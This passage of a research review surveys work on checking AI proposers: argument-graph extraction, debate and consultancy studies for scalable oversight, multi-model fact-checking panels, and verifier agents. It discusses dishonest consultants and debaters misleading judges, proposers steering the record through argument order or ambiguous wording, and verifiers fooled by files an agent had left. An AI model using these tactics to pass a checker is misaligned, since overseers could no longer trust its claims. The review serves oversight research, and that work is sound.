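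The formal ranking also rests on few results. Many pairs of debaters never debated each other, Mistral Medium never debated a person, and Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. The perceived ranking has more support, with 42 judgements for every pair. Crowdworkers agreed only weakly, but when they were grouped by age, gender or political leaning, most groups ranked the debaters in almost the same order.

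So the study gives good reason to think that readers' impressions are a poor guide to who will get an opponent to give in, but it doesn't show that people argue more logically than models. Somebody could test that with the same transcripts by having people encode the arguments and a program compute which opening claims survive.

### How well models record the structure of an argument

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) found that a model can argue well under formal rules without being good at keeping the record. They had GPT-4 Turbo debate under DE, the dialogue system that Yuan and colleagues designed to replace DC. They first had to limit the number of questions and add rules for conceding, because the model sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made. With these changes, it was an effective debater. People conceded in 10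 of 28 debates against it, compared with 1 of 10 against ChatGPT without the rules.

Five professional annotators then labelled the arguments in all 51 debates, including 13 between models. They recorded whether a speaker had given reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, how strong the argument was, and who had won. Four other models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) did the same. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the questions about reasons and arguments, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and averaged 0.3 at most.

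The annotators usually found that a speaker had given reasons for a thesis, but the models most often answered that there were none, and some frequently labeled a passage as not an argument at all. This error would be serious in a commitment store, because the system would record supported claims as unsupported and reject them by default.

The models' verdicts also often didn't match their own scores. On average, the models named the player whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so only 35% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators. Part of the inconsistency may come from the question itself, since even the annotators agreed only moderately on the winner (0.41). But the models also almost never called a draw, whereas the annotators called one in 24% of debates.

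De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the dialogue, and their 2026 version still reports that models can't show comprehension of argument quality or of whether supporting premises exist. Low agreement with human labels doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model could understand an argument but apply the scoring guide differently. The distinction hardly matters for a proposer-checker system, because a record that doesn't match how competent readers understand the text is bad whatever the model understood.

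Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models could infer the pattern of attack and support from the text alone. They took 19 short online debates and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, for which people had already drawn argument graphs. They removed the links, gave four models the arguments in their original order, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a gradual semantics closely related to DF-QuAD, which used the full graph and gave every argument a starting strength of 0.5.

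With simple instructions, the models' rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.11 with QuAD's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the correlation rose to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. This method also made the models write down the links they had inferred. A link counted as correct only if both arguments and the type of relation matched.

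| Debates | Arguments | Best average score for recovered links (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Online debates | 13 on average | 0.71 |
| Play, act 3 | 11 | 0.71 |
| Play, act 2 | 33 | 0.54 |
| Play, act 1 | 39 | 0.56 |

The order of the arguments also mattered when it shouldn't have. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing any links and repeated the test with Llama 3 70B. With the best instructions, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 for the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 for the play. A proposer can choose the length and order of its argument, so a system that depends on either gives the proposer some influence over the record.

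The models in both studies are well behind current ones, and larger models did better in the QuAD test, so the numbers are probably out of date. More recently, in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash as a reviewer of finished graphs. They took 112 short texts with graphs drawn by people and planted one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate label, a reference to something that didn't exist, or a set of arguments that supported each other in a circle. The model detected 96% to 100% of each type in at least one of three attempts.

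The model was less reliable on graphs with nothing wrong. It objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It objected more often when a graph contained an exception, which blocks an argument (13.8%, compared with 5.6% for the other graphs). The model sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument it blocked, although the instructions explained the difference. The remark about the caller in the patch example is such an exception. An ordinary program found every planted defect, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond, whereas the model took almost three seconds.

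Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend that programs check whatever has an exact definition, so that models review only the rest. This is sensible, but the rest includes most kinds of drift. A graph that used "check" in two senses, or had lost the word "should", could pass every structural test. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model would detect such errors, because all the planted defects were faults in graph structure.

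### Restricted formats

The proposer could reduce translation errors by filling in a form instead of writing a paragraph, which would leave less to translate. It would choose a type of move and give the number of the statement it is answering. *GroundWork* (2026) uses a similar format for people and models who analyse a set of documents together. It allows only certain links in its graph, such as from evidence to a claim, and only a fixed list of operations on the graph. The arguments extracted from the documents form a separate layer that nobody can change during the analysis.

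In Bąba and Chudziak's study, when the model generated graphs itself, it never put an invalid value in a field with a fixed list of options. The type of reasoning was a free-text field, and 24 of the 112 graphs (21%) contained a value there that was not a recognised type. A permitted value can still be wrong, however. All of PERSUASIO's labels were among the six permitted moves, but many of its test labels were incorrect.

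It helps if the proposer fills in the form itself. The system then doesn't have to guess whether the remark about the caller is a concession or which statement it attacks, and the proposer can't blame the translator for a bad choice. But the form doesn't resolve ambiguity in the wording of a statement, so "The caller does the check" can still be read in either sense.

### Asking a person to confirm

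*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) lets a human expert decide which statements conflict. The expert states a position and a language model questions it, which reverses the usual roles. The model keeps lists of what the expert has asserted and denied, and proposes "tensions", which are sets of these statements that may be incompatible. The expert can retract a statement, refine it, or contest the tension. Only tensions that the expert accepts enter the final knowledge base as inferences. Each statement and challenge has its own public page, so anyone can trace an inference back to the exchange that produced it.

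Allen tried this on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with an expert who had co-edited the PROV specifications. The model extracted 10 commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine accepted inferences. Six of the challenges matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented. The expert also withdrew the statement that a certain relation was enough to identify the same thing across contexts, after the model's questions reminded them of a fuller treatment in another document.

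This is encouraging, but it is one session with one expert, and Allen describes it as an illustration, not an evaluation. The method catches false conflicts well. If the model had claimed that "the patch removes a check" contradicts "the patch is safe", the expert could have contested it. But the method misses conflicts that the model never proposes, and Allen notes that neither party would know what was missing. The model also writes each commitment. The expert can correct the wording but doesn't have to approve it, and may not notice if a "should" is dropped.

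A proposer-checker system could require approval of the wording too, but the proposer's approval would not be enough. An honest proposer would restore a missing hedge if its absence made the proposer look wrong, but a dishonest one would approve any wording that helped it, including ambiguous wording. The checker therefore also needs to approve the statements it will rely on, which takes time that a busy reviewer may not have.

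### Signed links between prose and formal claims

In He and Liu's language Lara, each sentence has a formal counterpart, and a signed record shows who linked the two and whether anyone has reviewed the link. He and Liu point out that the program that checks the argument doesn't establish that the link is faithful. But when a verdict seems wrong, readers can use the signed record to find out whom to ask and where to look.

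Lara lets an author define a measured value once and refer to it by name in both the sentence and the formal claim. He and Liu's main example does this with the accuracy scores 0.71 and 0.74, so the prose can't show one number while the program compares another. But only the reviewer's judgement ties the surrounding words, such as "improves accuracy", to their formal counterparts.

Researchers who translate mathematics into Lean review such links more systematically. *M2F* (2026) describes a human audit that checks for changes in "for all" and "there exists", added or missing conditions and assumptions, and a weaker or stronger conclusion. In its textbook evaluation, an expert audited every theorem statement that the system had to prove, and none needed editing. Translation by models can therefore be very accurate when the source is precise.

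Other systems have models do part of the review. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores the assumptions and the conclusion separately and points out what has changed. In *Fyan* (2026), a model lists which part of the formal statement corresponds to which part of the source, and a fixed program checks that the list is complete and that the logical direction is right. If the formal statement differs in substance from the source, Lean must eventually verify a proof that the result carries over. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs the judge to give the exact words that each formal statement translates, which would make a dropped "should" easy to spot.

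Under those instructions, a statement also fails if it relies on a connecting fact missing from the source, even if that fact is true. This suits mathematics, where authors are supposed to state their assumptions, but it would rule out most everyday arguments, including the one about the caller. For a dialogue, it seems better to send the missing premise back to the speaker for approval, as with Xydis's moves.

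| Remedy | What it catches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted format | invalid moves, missing fields, links that the format doesn't allow | a permitted but wrong choice; ambiguous words; lost hedges |
| Person confirms conflicts | false conflicts | conflicts that the model doesn't propose; bad wording that nobody notices |
| Signed link | numbers that differ between the prose and the formal claim; approval by nobody in particular | a link that the reviewer approved by mistake |
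| Itemised review of the translation | dropped conditions, added assumptions, changes in strength or direction | vague words in the source |

The remedies work better together, and the checker doesn't have to approve everything. A program can remove each statement and attack one at a time, recompute the verdict, and show the reviewer only the ones whose removal changes it, next to the original words. For the patch, this might be two or three items. This test wouldn't reveal an attack that the translator had missed, so the reviewer would also need to see any sentence from the checker's side that has no link in the graph.

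Even then, the proposer and the checker can both approve "the caller does the check" without noticing that they mean different things by it. Lists of approved definitions help only if someone realises the word needs one, and few people would think to define "check". It is safer to replace the word with a claim the checker can test by running the code. "The caller rejects every position below 0 or above 9" means the same thing to both sides, and one call with −1 shows it is false.

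## Whether structured protocols make checkers more accurate

Even if a system records every statement correctly, its rules are worthwhile only if they help the checker accept fewer false claims without rejecting many more true ones. A fair test compares the protocol with the same model answering directly from the same evidence. Most protocols also use extra model calls and may give the checker new information, and either change could improve accuracy without any dialogue. For example, you could ask the model five times and take the majority answer, or give it the relevant document.

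Accuracy can also hide the error that matters most, which is accepting an unsafe patch. Suppose two checkers review the same 200 patches, of which 100 are safe. One accepts 90 safe patches and 30 unsafe ones, and the other accepts 70 safe patches and 10 unsafe ones. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first accepts three times as many unsafe patches.

### One adviser or two debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to judge answers to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In a consultancy, the judge questioned one expert who had read the story and argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In a debate, two experts argued for opposing answers. The experts, mostly students from a university debate team, could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine.

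Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The difference in wrong acceptances was larger, since dishonest consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time and dishonest debaters won 16% of debates. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as that judge. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

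Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with language models as debaters. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% in the baseline without debate. But the debaters had information that the judges lacked, so the gain, 28 percentage points in both cases, includes whatever the judges learned from them. It doesn't show how much the judges would have gained from reading the same information without a debate.

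Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added a direct-answer baseline and extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate also improved on direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

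*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects to the earlier design, arguing that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. This criticism is fair if the question is how much an ordinary adviser helps. But for a checker that doesn't trust its proposer, an adviser who argues for a false answer is the case to test.

### Later results with human and model judges

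In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

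The debate group started below chance, so its improvement may look larger than it is. People who guessed again would have ended near 50%, and no group answered twice without reading an argument. Debate probably still has a real effect, because people in another condition went from 52% to 63% after reading one, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even so, an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for a checker to rely on. Accuracy was higher, at 75%, for judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 28% of the total.

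Language models gained less. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has little room to improve through debate, and a persuasive wrong argument can make it much less accurate.

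Recent results also suggest that the effect depends on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, and human judges reached 70.1% accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

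### What an argument graph adds

Han and colleagues tested whether it helps to turn a debate into a graph and compute the result with gradual semantics. Their method, Qnt-Arg, has a language model write arguments from each speaker's perspective and rate the arguments and the links between them. A second model, which only scores fixed answer options, provides the starting strength of the main claim. The table gives accuracy on 2,186 questions from six debate datasets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main model.

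| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, an earlier argumentation method | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
| Qnt-Arg with DeepSeek in every role | 75.30% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning step by step | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Scoring model, direct answer | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg with both models | 78.41% |

The full method beats DeepSeek's direct answer by four percentage points, but most of that gain comes from using a second model for scoring. That model alone reached 76.99%, so the graph added 1.42 points, or about 31 questions. With DeepSeek in every role, the graph did worse than a majority vote over five DeepSeek answers.

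The formal calculation did improve accuracy. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the finished graph, with all its ratings and the scoring model's answer, and asked it to decide. DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time, while the formula, applied to the same material, gave the right answer 78.41% of the time. Part of the difference may come from DeepSeek rejecting correct answers from the scoring model, since it would have been right more often if it had always copied that model's answer.

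The graph was most useful when the scoring model was unsure. When that model's confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg introduced more errors (33) than it corrected (25). Adding a second layer tripled the number of arguments but changed the number of correct answers by only about two out of 2,186. When the main claim started at a neutral strength of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as when DeepSeek answered directly.

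These datasets mostly ask who won, such as which side gained more audience support or whether a petitioner won in the Supreme Court. Like the rankings in PERSUASIO, they measure success in a debate and not whether the winning claim was true. Han and colleagues' fact-checking experiments are closer to a checker's task. Their second method, Qlt-Arg, works out which retrieved passages belong to the grounded extension, then gives the final model all the passages with their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones. These are the results with ten passages per claim:

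| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek with passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Scoring model with passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG, an earlier argumentation method | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg only if the grounded extension leaves out a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

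On AVeriTeC, the passages raised DeepSeek's accuracy by ten points, and the better version of Qlt-Arg added another 2.5, so new evidence helped much more than the argument graph. On CONFACT, the passages didn't help by themselves, but Qlt-Arg added about two points. The better version on CONFACT was the worse one on the other two datasets, so a designer would have trouble choosing a version in advance.

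The grounded extension often added no information, because it contained every passage for 73% of CONFACT claims and 94% of DeepFact-Bench claims. On CONFACT, giving DeepSeek the list of accepted passages without the credibility scores lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. Giving it the scores alone raised accuracy only slightly, to 78.52%, while giving it both raised accuracy to 80.33%. A model may make poor use of the label "accepted" if it can't see why a passage was accepted.

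### Several copies of one model

Giving several copies of a model different roles is a common way to build a checker. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, set up a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. Each copy read the same claim and evidence, gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise its verdict. A fixed program combined the verdicts, mainly by majority. In each of six datasets, the evidence supported half the claims. The table shows how the panel's results differed from those of a single reference model, in percentage points.

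| Dataset | Accuracy | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| RAGTruth | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| Composed | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| HaluEval | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The largest gain in accuracy, on VitaminC, came from accepting more true claims and did nothing to keep out false ones. On RAGTruth the gain was small, but the panel caught many more unsupported claims. A designer worried about wrong acceptances might prefer the second result. (Ji counts an abstention as an error, so the last column doesn't translate exactly into wrong acceptances.)

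These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the reference model, GPT-5 mini, was not the model used in the panel. When Ji used another reference on three of the datasets, the panel's advantage on VitaminC and RAGTruth became a small disadvantage. Ji acknowledges that a proper test would compare the panel with one copy of GPT-5.5 Chat.

The panel's internal records show that second-round arguments were mostly close in meaning to those in the first, and that a copy's confidence barely predicted whether it was right. Ji also tested seven rewrites of the role instructions. The best version corrected seven of 120 test items, all ones on which the panel had abstained. Every version gave a wrong result on 49 of the 120. Ji concludes that discussion mainly moves the threshold for accepting a claim.

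Several copies of a model add little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 20 claims in 100. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 10. But suppose all three fall for the same misleading evidence on 15 claims, and each makes 5 independent errors among the rest. The majority is then wrong about 16, only slightly better than a single judge's 20. The errors in this example have a correlation of about 0.7, and Ji measured average correlations of 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86 between the three pairs of roles. If private tests are the only evidence for a patch, three copies of a model still can't examine them.

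Discussion between copies of the same model can even make them less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after deliberation. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, which also had varied personas, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

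### Roles, votes and model size on identical evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, made the comparison that most studies lack. They gave every procedure the same passages for 300 AVeriTeC claims and recorded the cost. One procedure, the Tribunal, works as follows:

1. An advocate and a challenger each offer quotations as evidence for or against the claim.
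2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passages.
3. An auditor decides what each quotation shows, without seeing what it was supposed to prove.
4. The program keeps the findings on which proposer and auditor agree, then derives a verdict or abstains.

The table compares it with single judges and a vote, using numbers derived from the reported verdicts. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and a wrong decision is any incorrect verdict other than "not enough information".

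| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 50 | 3,754 |
| Five readings by the 9B judge, majority | 196 | 212 | 49 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal with the 9B model | 164 | 166 | 36 | 17,244 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 28 | 3,824 |

The vote and the Tribunal used about the same number of tokens. The vote gave 32 more correct verdicts, but the Tribunal made 13 fewer wrong decisions because it abstained on nearly half the claims. The single 27B judge was the least accurate procedure in the table, but it made the fewest wrong decisions and used about a fifth as many tokens as the Tribunal. Nobody tested whether telling the 9B judge to be more cautious would also reduce its wrong decisions.

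The larger judge, the 27B model, was often strict about details. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the judge answered "not enough information", while the dataset counts the claim as supported. A human reviewer might reasonably agree with either answer. The models also ran in compressed form without extended reasoning, and the instructions came from earlier work with the 9B model, so the result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse judges.

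Pavlíček and colleagues also let the Tribunal override the 9B judge whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict. This gave 195 correct answers, one fewer than the vote, and replaced seven of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones. The outcome of a hearing depended mainly on the auditor. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the evidence. An auditor from another developer's model family didn't help, because the 27B Qwen judge and the similar-sized Gemma judge made more similar errors than the two Qwen judges did. Designers should therefore measure how much two models' errors overlap before relying on them as independent checks.

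In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The right response was usually to abstain, but the 9B judge ruled on 43 claims, the Tribunal on 38 and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal ruled that a passage about a prank website called React 365 refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It quoted the passage accurately, so the quotation passed the program's check, and the auditor did not flag it as irrelevant.

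### Critical questions without an answer key

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) applied Walton's critical questions to nine models' answers to 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the pattern of each argument and asked the questions for that pattern. Two judge models then scored whether the replies were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. In 18.2% of the scored defences, a reply or the defence as a whole failed at least one criterion. The rate was 1.0% for GPT-5.4, 50.6% for Llama 3.3 and 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

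These figures measure how well a model defends its answer, not whether the answer is right, because Henselmans and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas with no agreed answers. Most failures came from hedging under questioning, and models contradicted themselves outright in only 2.1% of cases. A checker shouldn't automatically penalise hedging, since an honest proposer ought to weaken its claim when a question exposes a gap. For example, if the reviewer asks whether the caller rejects −1, "I'm not sure" is a better answer than a confident false one.

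The test also compared the models' reasoning before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. The earlier reasoning held up slightly better in every model where the judges could score it, and in at least 20% of dilemmas the reasoning and the justification used different patterns of argument. A checker that questions only the final justification may be testing an argument the model didn't use. To find out whether critical questions improve accuracy, someone would have to repeat the test on claims with known answers and count wrong acceptances with and without the questions.

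### Running new checks

A checker that can run the patched function with −1 doesn't have to judge the proposer's account of what happens. Sun, Chen and colleagues built such a checker in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026). One model lists what the task requires without seeing the proposer's answer. Other models propose checks, run them on the delivered files and review the results, and a fixed program derives the verdict. The system withholds approval if the only support for the outcome is the record of the proposer's own actions. Under this rule, a report of private tests that nobody can run would not be enough.

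Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five completed attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the system chose successfully 30 times, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored only the written record. The scoring may have favoured the new system, because a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed, and a system with few possible verdicts is more likely to produce ties.

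They also let an agent use the system while it worked. The agent submitted claims, received any counterexamples, and could then correct its answer.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with / only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

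Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only when it had the verifier and 9 only when it did not, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In one mathematics problem, the agent gave a wrong value that was numerically indistinguishable from the right one. The verifier proved it wrong analytically, and the agent then found the right answer.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the checks themselves. The verifier made each run about ten times longer, and on two of the benchmarks it sent the agent back to work up to three times if the agent tried to finish without approval. The agent working alone did not get this extra time. Sun and colleagues leave a comparison using equal computation to future work. A useful baseline would give the unaided agent the same time and tell it to recheck its work.

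In one case, an agent wrote a fast function for a matrix calculation, and it passed the benchmark's tests. The verifier ran a new check on 4,083 inputs and found a 2 × 2 matrix for which the function's answer broke the condition stated in the task. Anyone can rerun the function on that matrix, so the rejection doesn't depend on trusting the verifier's judgement.

In two of the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, the system still marked a failed attempt as verified because the requirements it checked relied on files as the agent had left them. A check on the proposer's work provides new evidence only if its standard comes from a source the proposer couldn't change.
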